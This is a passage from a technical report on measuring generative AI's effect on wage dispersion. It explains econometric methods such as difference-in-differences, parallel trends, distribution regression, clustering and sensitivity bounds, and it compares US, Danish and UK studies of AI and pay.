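This is about one and a half times the change in the exposed occupation alone, even though nobody's pay has changed. If the extra applicants also push down starting pay in the less exposed occupation, its spread will usually widen further, which increases the false narrowing.

The mix of workers seems to be changing in some less exposed occupations. In October 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* showed larger employment gains among home health aides aged 22 to 25 than among older aides. These young aides may not have come from exposed occupations, though, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations. That finding does not cover graduates who would have become programmers but instead started in a less exposed job.

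Using comparison occupations that few people from exposed work enter would reduce the problem. Home health aides might be a poor comparison for customer service representatives but a better one for software developers. It would also help to examine changes in the spread of pay separately for the exposed and comparison occupations. If most of the estimated narrowing comes from a wider spread in the comparison group, AI is unlikely to have equalized pay in the exposed one.

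### Average pay as a second outcome

Some of these changes also affect average pay, which can help to tell them apart. The table gives the most likely directions of change in average pay and spread, for exposed occupations unless otherwise noted.

| Cause | Average pay | Spread of pay | Likely error in a DiD on spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer juniors | Rises | Usually falls | False narrowing |
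| More experience required | Rises | Usually falls | False narrowing |
| AI takes the easy tasks | Either way | Usually rises | Hidden narrowing |
| Remote work | Either way | Either way | Either way |
| Higher interest rates | Either way | Usually falls | False narrowing |
| Pay transparency | Little change, or either way | Falls | False narrowing |
| Higher minimum wages | Rises in the comparison group | Falls in the comparison group | Hidden narrowing |
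| Earlier trends | Either way | Either way | Either way |
| Spillovers | Falls in the comparison group | Usually rises in the comparison group | False narrowing |

A shock that changes everyone's pay by the same percentage changes the average but not the relative spread. Higher interest rates would do this if employers in exposed industries cut all raises equally, which would bias a study's estimate of AI's effect on average pay. Pay transparency could change only the spread, if employers funded raises for underpaid workers by giving others smaller raises.

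Average pay rises when an occupation loses junior workers, but also when AI helps weaker workers earn more, so it cannot identify the cause by itself. Headcounts and pay at each level of experience would separate the two. Losing juniors lowers their headcount but leaves pay at each level the same, while help from AI raises weaker workers' pay relative to that of stronger colleagues with the same experience.

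## How should the effect be estimated?

A regression extends the two-by-two comparison of agents and packers to many occupations and years. With the coefficient of variation (CV) of pay as the measure of spread, the event-study equation is:

log Sₒₜ = αₒ + λₜ + Σₖ βₖ × Eₒ × 1[t = k] + εₒₜ

The sum runs over every year k except 2022, the base year.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| log Sₒₜ | Logarithm of the CV of pay in occupation o in year t |
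| αₒ | A constant for each occupation, which absorbs permanent differences such as lawyers' wide range of pay |
| λₜ | A constant for each year, which absorbs changes common to all occupations |
| Eₒ | The occupation's exposure score, from before ChatGPT's release |
| 1[t = k] | 1 in year k and 0 in other years |
| βₖ | The extra change in log CV between 2022 and year k for each additional unit of exposure |
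| εₒₜ | Everything else, including sampling error |

Suppose exposure runs from 0 to 1 and the β for 2025 is −0.20. Then between 2022 and 2025, the log CV fell by 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 more in an occupation with a score of 0.6 than in one with a score of 0.1. The CV in the more exposed occupation therefore fell by about 9.5% relative to the CV in the less exposed one.

As in the two-group comparison, the β coefficients measure only differences between more and less exposed occupations. Any effect that AI has on all occupations equally becomes part of λₜ.

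Azar and colleagues use an extended version of this equation to study median pay, and the same version would work for the spread. They follow each occupation separately in each industry and replace λₜ with a constant for each industry in each year. The regression then compares, for example, accountants and receptionists in banking in the same year, so a bad year that affects all bank staff equally doesn't affect the estimate. They also control for each occupation's suitability for remote work, letting its effect vary by year. Shocks that affect an occupation in every industry would still bias the estimate if they are related to exposure.

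Researchers often replace the yearly coefficients with a single one for all years after 2022. This gives a more precise average, but only the yearly coefficients show whether occupations were already on different trends before then.

### Parallel trends in one measure but not another

Suppose AI has no effect and everyone in two occupations gets a raise of $5 an hour. In each occupation, half the workers earn a lower wage and half earn a higher one.

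| | Packers before | Packers after | Agents before | Agents after | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $12, $18 | $17, $23 | $24, $36 | $29, $41 | |
| Variance | 9 | 9 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| CV | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.171 | +0.021 |
| Log variance | 0.041 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.030 | +0.007 |

Parallel trends hold for the variance, so a difference-in-differences (DiD) on the variance correctly gives zero. They fail for the CV and the log variance, because $5 is a larger percentage raise for the packers. A DiD on either measure would wrongly show AI widening the spread among agents. With equal percentage raises, as in an earlier example, parallel trends hold for the relative measures but not for the variance.

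Roth and Sant'Anna (2022), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, work out when this choice does not matter for averages. Parallel trends hold for average pay, average log pay and the average of every other increasing function of pay only under a strict condition. Without treatment, the share of workers below each pay level must change by the same number of percentage points in both groups. They show that this is possible in essentially three situations:

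- Treatment is as good as random.
- Neither group's pay distribution would have changed without treatment.
- Each group combines a part for which treatment is as good as random with a part whose pay distribution would not have changed.

Exposure to AI is far from random across occupations, and pay distributions changed a great deal after the pandemic. A researcher therefore has to explain why parallel trends should hold for the particular measure in the study.

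Even Roth and Sant'Anna's condition does not guarantee parallel trends in a measure of spread. Suppose half the workers in each occupation are young, and their pay rises from $10 to $15 an hour for reasons unrelated to AI. Older packers still earn $25 and older agents still earn $45. The condition holds, and average pay rises by $2.50 in both occupations. But the variance falls by 31 among packers and 81 among agents, while the CV falls by 0.18 among packers and 0.14 among agents. A DiD would show a false narrowing if it used the variance and a false widening if it used the CV.

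We can avoid this problem by estimating the whole pay distribution that agents would have had without AI, and only then calculating its spread. In this example, half the packers moved from $10 to $15. Making the same change to the agents' distribution gives $15 and $45, with a CV of 0.50. The agents' actual CV is also 0.50, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

Researchers can partly test the condition because, if it holds, the predicted share of workers at any pay level cannot be negative. Roth and Sant'Anna applied this test to US minimum-wage increases. With 2007 as the starting year and 2015 as the end year, the method predicted negative shares of workers at about $5 to $7 an hour, so they rejected the condition. With 2010 as the starting year, they could not reject it. Passing the test does not show that the condition holds.

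### Methods that estimate the whole distribution

*Changes-in-changes*, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens introduced in 2006, matches workers by pay. Suppose an agent earned $16 an hour before AI, which was then the 60th percentile of packers' pay. If that percentile is now $19, the method predicts that she would now earn $19 without AI. Repeating this for every agent gives the full predicted distribution of agents' pay. Because the method uses only ranks, the prediction is the same whether the researcher works in dollars or logs.

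The method assumes that pay without AI depends on one unobserved characteristic, such as ability, and that in any given year the same ability earns the same pay in both occupations. It also assumes that the distribution of ability within each occupation does not change, which a freeze on hiring juniors would violate. Finally, it needs packers who earned as much as each agent did, and the table above has none because every agent earned more than every packer.

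*Distribution regression* models the share of workers who earn less than each pay level. Suppose the share earning less than $25 an hour rises from 50% to 70% in the comparison occupation, and starts at 90% in the exposed one. Adding the same 20 points would give an impossible 110%. *A simple distributional difference-in-differences estimator for univariate and bivariate outcomes* (Fernández-Val, van Vuuren and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by transforming the shares first, for example into log odds. The odds in the comparison occupation rise from 1 to 2.33, so the exposed occupation's odds of 9 are multiplied by 2.33 to give 21, or a share of 95.5%.

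This approach assumes that, without AI, the transformed share at each pay level would have changed by the same amount in both occupations. The assumption fails if a minimum-wage rise moves many packers from $14 to $15 but affects few agents. Whether it holds also depends on the transformation, since shares that move in parallel in log odds may not do so on another scale. As with changes-in-changes, the two occupations' pay ranges must overlap. Fernández-Val and colleagues extend their method to two outcomes at once, which could be useful for studying output and pay together.

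The L-moments approach that Schindl and colleagues published in October 2026 is less demanding. A researcher who studies only spread needs parallel trends only in the second L-moment, which is half the average gap between two workers drawn at random. Higher L-moments measure asymmetry and other features of shape. Assuming parallel trends in all L-moments means assuming that, without AI, every percentile would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

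The Gini coefficient is the second L-moment divided by the average (the first L-moment), so estimating an effect on it requires parallel trends in both. In the example with the $5 raise, the agents' average rises from $30 to $35 and their second L-moment stays at 3. The packers' data correctly predict both, giving a predicted Gini without AI of 3/35 = 0.086. This equals the actual Gini, so the estimated effect is zero. A DiD on the Gini itself would give an estimated effect of +0.011.

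Researchers who use L-moments must still choose between measuring pay in dollars and in logs. If everyone gets a 10% raise, the second L-moment of pay in dollars rises from 1.5 to 1.65 among packers and from 3 to 3.3 among agents, so parallel trends fail. With log pay, parallel trends would hold in this case but fail if everyone got the same dollar raise. They can also fail if the mix of workers in each occupation changes.

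All three methods need individual pay records, or at least a detailed pay distribution for each group. A few published percentiles are not enough. The basic versions of these methods compare two groups, so the researcher has to divide occupations into exposed and less exposed.

### One release date or many

If firms adopt AI on different dates, the usual regression can give seriously wrong estimates. Suppose firm A introduces an assistant in 2023, firm B in 2024 and firm C in 2026. The assistant lowers the CV of output in A and B by 0.02 in the first year and by a total of 0.06 by the second. Between 2023 and 2024, the CV therefore falls by 0.04 in A and 0.02 in B, and stays the same in C.

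A regression with a constant for each firm and each year partly uses A as a comparison for B. That comparison gives −0.02 − (−0.04) = +0.02, as if the assistant had widened the spread in B. Callaway and Sant'Anna's 2021 estimator compares B only with firms that have not yet adopted the assistant, in this case C, and gives the correct −0.02.

Chen and Meng propose this estimator for their panel of US occupations. But ChatGPT became available to every occupation on the same date, so there are no earlier adopters to contaminate the comparison. Azar and colleagues make this point about their study of the release. The estimator does no harm here, because with one date it reduces to an ordinary comparison of treated and untreated groups. However, its standard form needs a yes-or-no treatment, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff and discard the differences in exposure among occupations on the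 same side of it.

The estimator suits data on firms or teams that introduced AI on different dates, such as data from the software company whose support agents received their assistant in stages. The researcher would calculate the spread of output within each team every month. Without the tool, that spread would need to follow parallel trends in teams that received it early and late, which is doubtful if managers gave it first to teams where weak agents were already improving. Once every team has the tool, no comparison group remains, so the estimator cannot measure longer-term effects.

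### The extra assumption for graded exposure

Occupations differ in how exposed they are to AI, so many researchers use each occupation's exposure score instead of splitting occupations into two groups. *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* (Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna, 2021) shows that this requires more than the ordinary parallel trends assumption.

Suppose AI lowers the CV by 0.08 among support agents, who have an exposure of 0.6, and by 0.06 among bookkeepers, who have an exposure of 0.3. The difference suggests that raising exposure from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers the CV by 0.02. But suppose that with an exposure of only 0.3, the agents' CV would have fallen by 0.03. For agents, the extra exposure then lowers the CV by 0.05:

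−0.08 − (−0.06) = [−0.08 − (−0.03)] + [−0.03 − (−0.06)] = −0.05 + 0.03

The +0.03 is a bias that arises because bookkeepers respond more strongly than agents to the same exposure. To rule it out, a researcher must assume what Callaway and colleagues call *strong parallel trends*, which here means that occupations with different scores would have responded alike, on average, to the same exposure. This assumption is hard to defend for the spread of output, because AI may narrow gaps on routine tasks and widen them on tasks that need judgment. The problem cannot be detected in data from before ChatGPT's release, when no occupation had yet responded to ChatGPT.

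The regression also fits a straight line through all levels of exposure. Callaway and colleagues show that the regression typically gives more weight to exposure levels near the average than to extreme ones. If AI narrows the spread only in occupations with exposure scores above 0.6, a single coefficient may misstate the average effect.

A straight line can also describe the relationship between exposure and pay poorly. Among the 767 US occupations in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), median pay rises with exposure up to scores of 0.4 to 0.5 and then falls. Estimating a separate effect for each band of exposure, relative to the lowest band, would show whether the effect changes steadily as exposure rises.

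Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2025), in *AI Is Already Eroding Wages*, gave each firm an exposure score based on its mix of occupations. They counted the top four-fifths of firms as treated and used the bottom fifth as the comparison group. This avoids assuming that the effect changes in a straight line with exposure, but it groups firms just above the cutoff with the most exposed firms. They therefore also estimated the effect separately for each fifth.

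In the August 2026 version of their paper, Azar and colleagues used continuous exposure for occupations within industries and for narrower groups of workers within firms. In their occupation data, a small group has exposure near zero and most employment clusters around 0.55. The continuous score uses these differences in exposure without a cutoff, but interpreting the coefficient as the effect of more exposure requires the strong parallel trends assumption. They state that their estimates compare more and less exposed units, not treated and untreated ones.

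The two versions also use different base years. The 2025 version counts 2022 as the first treated year and compares later years with 2021, although ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Any change between 2021 and 2022, such as the response to rising interest rates, therefore becomes part of the estimated effect. The 2026 version uses 2022 as the last year before treatment. Its data on new positions count jobs that began in December toward the following year, so 2022 contains no positions created after the release.

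Data on actual AI use may allow a different comparison. de Chaisemartin, D'Haultfœuille and colleagues (2022), in *Difference-in-Differences for Continuous Treatments and Instruments with Stayers*, compare units whose treatment changes with units that started at the same level and stayed there. For example, among firms where 20% of staff used AI in 2025, a researcher could compare those where use rose to 60% with those where it stayed at 20%. This comparison assumes that outcomes in the two groups would have followed the same trend if AI use had stayed at 20% in both. Checking whether their outcomes followed similar trends in earlier years gives some evidence on that assumption.

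The basic version of this method assumes that last year's AI use does not affect this year's outcome. This assumption probably fails for pay, because employers often base pay on past performance. De Chaisemartin and colleagues offer a version that allows for effects delayed by up to a chosen number of periods.

### Comparing tasks within the same job

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues compare tasks with different exposure to AI within the same firm, occupation and year. They searched online résumés for employees who build AI systems and extracted about a million descriptions of what the systems do. They used a language model to measure how similar each description is to each of roughly 20,000 O*NET tasks. A task's exposure in a firm depends on the share of the firm's AI applications that closely match it and on how many applications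 the firm has.

For analysts at the bank JPMorgan Chase, for example, they ask whether job ads came to mention skills for modeling fraud less often relative to skills for communicating with clients. They then subtract the average change for the same skills across all firms. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in demandⱼₒ𝒇ₜ = β × exposureⱼ𝒇ₜ + αₒ𝒇ₜ + κⱼₜ + error

Here j is the task, o the occupation, 𝒇 the firm and t the year. The term αₒ𝒇ₜ absorbs anything that affects all tasks equally in one occupation at one firm in one year, such as a local hiring freeze. The term κⱼₜ absorbs economy-wide trends in each task. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure reduces demand for the related skills by about 2% over five years.

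Hampole and colleagues study demand for skills, mostly before generative AI, but the same design could be used for the spread of output. Suppose that after a company introduces an AI assistant for tickets, the CV of its agents' output falls by 0.10 on tickets and by 0.03 on phone calls. At companies without such a tool, the CV falls by 0.02 more on tickets than on calls. The estimated effect is:

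(−0.10 + 0.03) − (−0.02) = −0.05

This design fits the prediction about AI better than a comparison of occupations does, because the prediction is about tasks. It also rules out many rival explanations, but not all. If the company stops hiring beginners, and beginners lag further behind experienced agents on tickets than on calls, the spread will narrow more on tickets even if AI has no effect. Agents may also use the time they save on tickets to handle more calls, so AI could change the spread on both tasks.

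The larger obstacle is that most employees receive one salary for the whole job, so the task-level design can show whether their output became more equal but not whether their pay did.

### Small groups and weights

Estimating a spread takes more data than estimating an average. If log pay follows a bell curve, the standard error of an estimated standard deviation is about 1/√(2(n − 1)) of the true standard deviation, where n is the number of workers. This is 10% for about 50 workers, 5% for about 200 and 1% for about 5,000. Real pay data usually contain more extreme values than a bell curve would produce, which make the estimates noisier.

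Random noise in the outcome makes the estimate of β less precise but does not bias it. A change in group size, however, can bias it. If a researcher calculates the variance by dividing by n instead of n − 1, the result is on average (n − 1)/n of the true value. When the number of agents surveyed in a city falls from 10 to 5, this fraction drops from 0.90 to 0.80, so the measured variance falls by 11% on average even if the true variance is unchanged. Dividing by n − 1 corrects the variance, but there is no equally simple correction for percentile ratios in very small groups.

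*Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) estimates how much an extra year of schooling or experience adds to pay, and how this premium changed in exposed occupations relative to others. Suppose a year of experience adds 4% to pay in both groups before AI. Afterward, it adds 3% in exposed occupations and 3.8% in the others. The estimate is −0.8 percentage points, which means pay gaps between experienced and inexperienced workers narrowed more in exposed occupations. This method uses every worker's record directly instead of calculating a spread for each group, but it misses changes in pay gaps among people with the same schooling and experience.

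The choice of weights can also change the estimate substantially. Giving every occupation equal weight estimates the effect for the average occupation, while weighting by employment estimates it for the average worker and reduces the influence of small, noisy groups. Meng and Chen found a relative decline of 0.127 in logs in young workers' employment in national survey data. The decline was only 0.020, and no longer statistically significant, when they gave each combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

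Employment weights should use data from before ChatGPT's release, because AI may change how many people work in each occupation. Azar and colleagues use employment in 2022. They multiply it by a second weight to make exposure less closely related to suitability for remote work, broad occupational group and industry. This second weight is larger for occupations whose exposure is unusual given those characteristics.

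### Clustering the standard errors

A dataset can contain far fewer independent observations than rows. For example, a change in tax law may raise accountants' pay in banks, law firms and real estate companies, and all these accountants have the same exposure score. Researchers allow for such shared shocks by *clustering*, which means calculating standard errors on the assumption that errors may be related within a group but not between groups. Rows that share the same exposure should be in the same group, so a study that uses occupational scores should usually cluster by occupation.

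In their regressions on occupational wage data, Azar and colleagues cluster standard errors by three-digit industry. The data contain 3,092 combinations of occupation and industry but only 431 occupations, so each occupation appears in about seven industries on average. Clustering by industry allows errors to be correlated among everyone in banking, but it assumes that errors for accountants in banks are uncorrelated with errors for accountants in law firms.

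For example, if an occupation appears in seven industries and the errors for each pair of industries have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance of the estimate is 1 + 6 × 0.5 = 4 times what it would be with unrelated errors, so the standard error is twice as large. The correlation in Azar and colleagues' data may be higher or lower, so their standard errors are not necessarily wrong by this much.

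The data also cover only 37 four-digit industries, which combine into even fewer three-digit ones, and the usual formulas often overstate precision when there are few clusters. Clustering by both occupation and industry would deal with the first problem, but the small number of industries would still call for a method designed for few clusters, such as the wild cluster bootstrap. Azar and colleagues cluster by both firm and occupation in their regressions on online résumés.

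Clustering by industry was more defensible in their 2025 version, because exposure varied by firm and each firm belonged to one industry. The clusters therefore kept all of a firm's data together, but there were again few clusters. *Who Uses AI?* (2026) has a mismatch similar to the one in the occupational wage regressions, because its exposure scores vary by occupation but it clusters by state. The mismatch matters less in this study, because its main purpose is to show how much the estimates change with the choice of exposure score.

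### Placebo dates and bounds on different trends

A *placebo test* repeats the analysis for a date when nothing relevant happened. For example, a researcher could use data from 2015 to 2019 and pretend that ChatGPT came out at the end of 2017. If differences within exposed occupations clearly narrowed after that date, that would suggest that the method picks up other trends. In the US occupational wage data, estimates less than three years apart share survey responses, so a placebo effect would appear gradually, as a real one would.

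It also helps to test all the coefficients from before ChatGPT together, as *Who Uses AI?* does. Testing five independent coefficients separately at the usual 5% threshold gives about a 23% chance that at least one looks significant by accident. A joint test keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%.

Passing these tests does not prove that trends would have stayed parallel after 2022. In *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023), Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth show how to calculate how different the trends would have to be to overturn a result. In one version, the researcher assumes that, from one year to the next, the trends would have differed after treatment by at most M times the largest such difference before treatment.

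The two invented event studies from the start of the report, which both put the relative change in the agents' CV by 2024 at −0.08, show how this works. Ignoring sampling error, the possible effects of AI by 2024 are:

| | Largest yearly change before AI | Range if M = 0.5 | Range if M = 1 | M at which zero becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady gap before AI | 0.01 | −0.09 to −0.07 | −0.10 to −0.06 | 4 |
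| Gap already closing | 0.04 | −0.12 to −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.00 | 1 |

With M = 1, for example, the trends in the first study could have diverged by up to 0.01 in 2023 and another 0.01 in 2024, so the estimate of −0.08 could be wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction. The trends would have to diverge four times as fast as they ever had before to explain the whole narrowing without AI. In the second study, the earlier divergence would explain the whole narrowing if it continued at the same rate.

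Another version assumes that the earlier difference in trends continues in a nearly straight line. If the line is exactly straight, the first study's estimate stays at −0.08, because the gap was not changing just before AI. In the second study, the trend accounts for the whole 0.08, so the estimated effect is zero.

These bounds depend on what happened before AI. If the years before 2022 were unusually calm, the bounds may be too narrow even with M above 1. The pandemic creates the opposite problem, because a single large swing in 2020 can make the bounds too wide to be informative. A researcher can report the bounds with and without the pandemic years, and should choose which years to include before seeing the results.

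## What have the stronger studies of AI and pay found?

The stronger studies of AI and pay differ widely in their results, and they mostly measure average pay rather than its spread. They cover several years before and after ChatGPT's release, unlike Georgieff's study, which ends in 2018, or Chen and Meng's regressions, which end in 2023.

| Study | Country, latest data | Comparison | Pay measure | Result |
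|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azar and colleagues | US, 2025 | More and less exposed occupations in the same industry | Median hourly pay | 4.9% lower |
| Azar and colleagues | US, June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations in the same firm | Estimated starting pay | 10.8% lower |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | AI users and non-users | Monthly earnings | No effect found |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | Base pay | Little difference |
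| Henseke and colleagues | UK, early 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | Hourly pay | About 2% lower, after an earlier decline |

### Lower relative pay in exposed US occupations

Azar and colleagues studied office-based industries such as finance, information and professional services. In official data, median pay followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI before 2022. By 2025, pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen 4.9% relative to pay in those at the 10th percentile. They found no significant difference in employment.

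These are relative falls. If pay rises by 10% in the less exposed occupation and by 4.6% in the more exposed one, pay in the more exposed occupation has fallen by 4.9% relative to the other, even though pay rose in both.

Azar and colleagues used Revelio's data to compare starting pay across occupations within the same firm and year, adjusting for local conditions. Relative starting pay in occupations exposed to AI was about 4% lower in 2023 and 10.8% lower by the first half of 2026. Controlling for new hires' education and experience hardly changed the average result.

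People in exposed jobs also moved directly to another employer less often. The annual rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level. Workers often get a raise by changing employers, and those who stay can use outside offers to bargain. Pay differences could therefore change because some workers get fewer outside offers, even if AI has not changed differences in output.

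### Doubts about the size of the fall

The official figure is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 9%. It also depends on the weights that Azar and colleagues use to make exposure less closely related to remote work, occupational group and industry. Over the same range of exposure, the average fall for 2023 to 2025 is 4.6% with these weights and about 1.3% without them.

The timing of the estimated fall in pay is also odd, at 6.7% in 2024 and 4.9% in 2025. Half the survey responses behind the 2024 figures came from before ChatGPT's release, so pay in the other half would have had to fall by roughly 13% to produce that year's estimate, unless the government's updating of older wages carried some of the fall into the earlier responses. A lasting fall should also have looked larger in 2025, when five-sixths of the responses came from after the release, though the difference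 between the two years may be due to chance.

Revelio estimates starting pay with a model, so a change in the model or its data could make pay appear to fall when it had not. Azar and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the pay that employers state in job ads, and found a fall of 8.7% by 2026, which the model alone cannot explain. But pay-transparency laws changed which employers state pay at about the same time as ChatGPT's release. Comparing jobs in the same area and year removes the laws' average effect, but not any additional effect they had on occupations exposed to AI.

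Another objection is that starting pay fell in 2023, which is early for AI to have been the cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet made the same point about employment.

### What the results by rank imply about spread

Azar and colleagues also estimated changes in starting pay by seniority. By 2026, relative pay had fallen by about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones. The estimated fall of 1.8% for senior positions was not statistically significant. Pay for junior positions fell among workers of all ages, including those over 40.

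If junior pay falls most, the pay gap between ranks widens. The table applies the three estimates to the mean log pay that Azar and colleagues report for each rank.

| Rank | Share of new positions | Mean log pay | Estimated change | Mean log pay after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 50.7% | 10.007 | −7.5% | 9.929 |
| Mid-level | 30.8% | 10.544 | −3.2% | 10.511 |
| Senior | 18.5% | 11.035 | −1.8% | 11.017 |

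Senior pay rises from 2.80 to 2.97 times junior pay. The variance of log pay between ranks rises from 0.158 to 0.179, a 13% increase.

This covers only one part of the spread, because people of the same rank also earn different amounts:

total variance = variance between ranks + average variance within ranks

Suppose the average variance within ranks is 0.10, which makes the total variance 0.258. If the variance within ranks doesn't change, the total rises by 8%, to 0.279. But if AI also helps weaker workers catch up with others of the same rank, and the variance within ranks falls to 0.07, the total drops by about 4%, to 0.249. The average effects by rank are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell whether total variance rose or fell.

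The illustration also doesn't estimate the pay gap for any single occupation, because the mean pay figures combine many occupations. Some of the gap between ranks may exist because senior positions are more common in better-paid occupations. The figures also cover only new positions, and Revelio's estimates don't show many of the differences within a rank.

The size of the widening in pay between juniors and seniors is also uncertain. The fall in pay was statistically significant for juniors but not for seniors, which does not establish that the two falls differ. By 2026, the gap had widened by an estimated 6 log points or so, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0 to 12 if the junior and senior estimates are independent. Averaged over 2023 to 2026, the widening was about 2.5 log points and not statistically significant.

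The results by rank also do not match the overall result. Weighted by each rank's share of new positions, they imply a fall of about 5%, less than half the 10.8% for all positions. A shift toward junior positions in exposed occupations could explain the difference, but Lambert and Schindler found that the junior share of new hires had fallen. The samples may also differ, because each rank's estimate can use only the firms and places that hired at that rank.

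Lambert and Schindler also used Revelio's pay estimates, but they covered more industries and a period ending in 2025. After accounting for remote work, they estimated that AI had almost no effect on the same gap between ranks. Until someone explains why the results differ, the evidence that AI has widened this gap is weak.

### No change in average earnings in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used AI chatbots at work with people who did not, in the same 11 occupations. In a simple comparison, users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than non-users without such encouragement, and other users earned about 4% more. But both groups of users already earned more before ChatGPT existed. The differences disappeared when Humlum and Vestergaard compared changes in earnings over time.

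Their estimates rule out an average effect on earnings of more than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's release. They found no effect on hourly pay or hours worked. Earnings did not change measurably even for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day. No occupation showed a significant effect, although the estimates for individual occupations are less precise.

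The spread of earnings could still have changed. Suppose AI raises the pay of the weaker half of users by 3% and lowers the pay of the stronger half by 3%. If the two halves earn the same total amount, Humlum and Vestergaard's average effect would still be zero, but the ratio of the stronger half's pay to the weaker half's would fall by about 6%.

Some users did earn more after moving to another occupation. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed people, but they were too few to affect the average. Such moves can also change the spread of pay in the occupations people leave and join.

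### Little change in US base pay

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that adjustment in the US came through employment rather than base pay. Base pay followed similar trends across age groups and levels of AI exposure, despite the 19% employment gap for young workers.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at two narrower groups, because a change in who was employed could have hidden a change in pay. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew more slowly in jobs exposed to AI, for both young and older workers. Among new hires, young workers' starting pay had no clear relationship with exposure, while older workers' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. The researchers describe all these differences as small compared with the change in employment.

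AI may also have opposite effects on pay that roughly cancel out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Autor and Thompson's argument that automating a job's simpler tasks can raise its pay, because the remaining work requires more expertise, while automating its expert tasks can lower its pay.

### A decline in the UK that began before ChatGPT

Henseke and colleagues followed the hourly pay of 279,709 UK employees from 2017 to early 2026. They compared occupations at roughly the 81st and 29th percentiles of exposure, after accounting for workers' age, sex, education and country of birth. The table gives the pay advantage of the more exposed occupations relative to its 2022 level, in log points.

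| 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3.1 | +3.3 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −0.1 | 0 | +0.3 | −1.7 | −3.7 | −4.6 |

The advantage had already shrunk by about 3 points before ChatGPT, so parallel trends did not hold. It changed little from 2021 to 2023 and then began to shrink again. If the average rate of decline from 2017 to 2022 had continued, the figure for 2025 would have been about −1.9, roughly half the actual change. If the flat period is a better basis for comparison, the later fall looks new. Henseke and colleagues do not attribute the later fall to AI.

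Because exposed occupations tend to pay more, this decline brought average pay in different occupations closer together, but not necessarily pay within an occupation.

### Why the results differ

Azar and colleagues found a larger fall in starting pay than in median pay. This could be because starting pay adjusts faster, or because the official data include older survey responses. Neither explains why the US payroll results showed no clear relationship between exposure and young new hires' pay, although Azar and colleagues found lower pay for junior positions even among people aged 22 to 30.

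The Danish study compares users with non-users, and the others compare occupations by exposure. Suppose AI leads employers to pay all bookkeepers 5% less, whether or not they use it. Comparing bookkeepers who use AI with those who don't would show no effect, while comparing bookkeepers with a less exposed occupation would show a 5% fall. Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that this happened in Denmark, because the 11 exposed occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of the country's total earnings and hours.

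Timing may matter more, because the Danish data end in December 2024 and the largest falls in the UK and in US starting pay came later. In the UK, the relative fall in 2024 was only 1.7 log points. A study of Danish earnings in 2025 and 2026 might therefore find an effect that did not exist earlier.

National differences in how employers set pay are another possible explanation, but fixed pay scales cannot explain the whole Danish result, because software developers and marketing staff in Denmark negotiate pay individually and their earnings did not change measurably either. Local labor supply can also differ. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* found that wages fell in the more exposed neighborhoods as the supply of workers there surged. More competition for jobs could have lowered pay there even if AI had no effect.

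The two US studies also measure pay differently. The payroll data cover only base pay, so they would not show a fall in pay if employers cut bonuses first. The payroll sample covers more industries, including manufacturing, whereas Azar and colleagues found significant falls in starting pay only in information, finance and professional services. Firm size makes the disagreement harder to explain, because large firms are overrepresented in the payroll data and Azar and colleagues found the biggest falls in large firms.

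### Pay gaps by schooling and experience

*Practice Makes Perfect* comes closer to measuring spread within occupations because it estimates the pay premiums for schooling and experience. It uses Current Population Survey data from 2018 to June 2026 to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with the least exposed quarter.

Before ChatGPT's release, each extra year of schooling added 7.5 log points to pay in exposed occupations. Afterward, this premium fell by 0.55 log points relative to the change in less exposed occupations. For two workers whose schooling differs by four years, the pay gap would shrink from 30 log points to 27.8.

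The results for experience are mixed. The pay gain from an extra year of experience rose by 0.26 log points for someone with 3 years, did not change significantly for someone with 15, and fell by 0.12 log points for someone with 25. Added together, these changes widened the pay gap between a beginner and someone with 18 years of experience by about 2.8 log points. Pay for someone with 36 years fell by about the same amount relative to someone with 18, which narrowed the gap between them if the more experienced person earned more.

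Azar and colleagues' results by rank are consistent with the wider gap early in careers. But neither study measures pay differences among people with the same schooling and experience, where the narrowing that Chen and Meng predict might appear.

The schooling result alone would have only a small effect on the total spread of pay. Suppose the standard deviation of schooling in an occupation is two years and the variance of log pay is 0.25. Ignoring any link between schooling and experience, schooling's contribution to the variance would fall by 14%, from 0.0225 to 0.0193. This would reduce the total variance by only about 1.3%.

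A change in who works in exposed occupations, such as employers hiring only the strongest beginners, could also produce these results.

How a study treats top-coded pay also matters. In the survey, 11.5% of observations in the most exposed occupations are top-coded, compared with 0.7% in the least exposed. *Practice Makes Perfect* treats these earnings as known only to exceed a limit. Applying one limit to every year gives almost the same fall in the schooling premium, 0.53 log points. Absawy (2026) used the same survey and found that the education premium had risen. The 2023 change in top-coding could explain part of the disagreement, because it raised the recorded pay of many highly educated people in exposed occupations.

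## What would a complete study look like?

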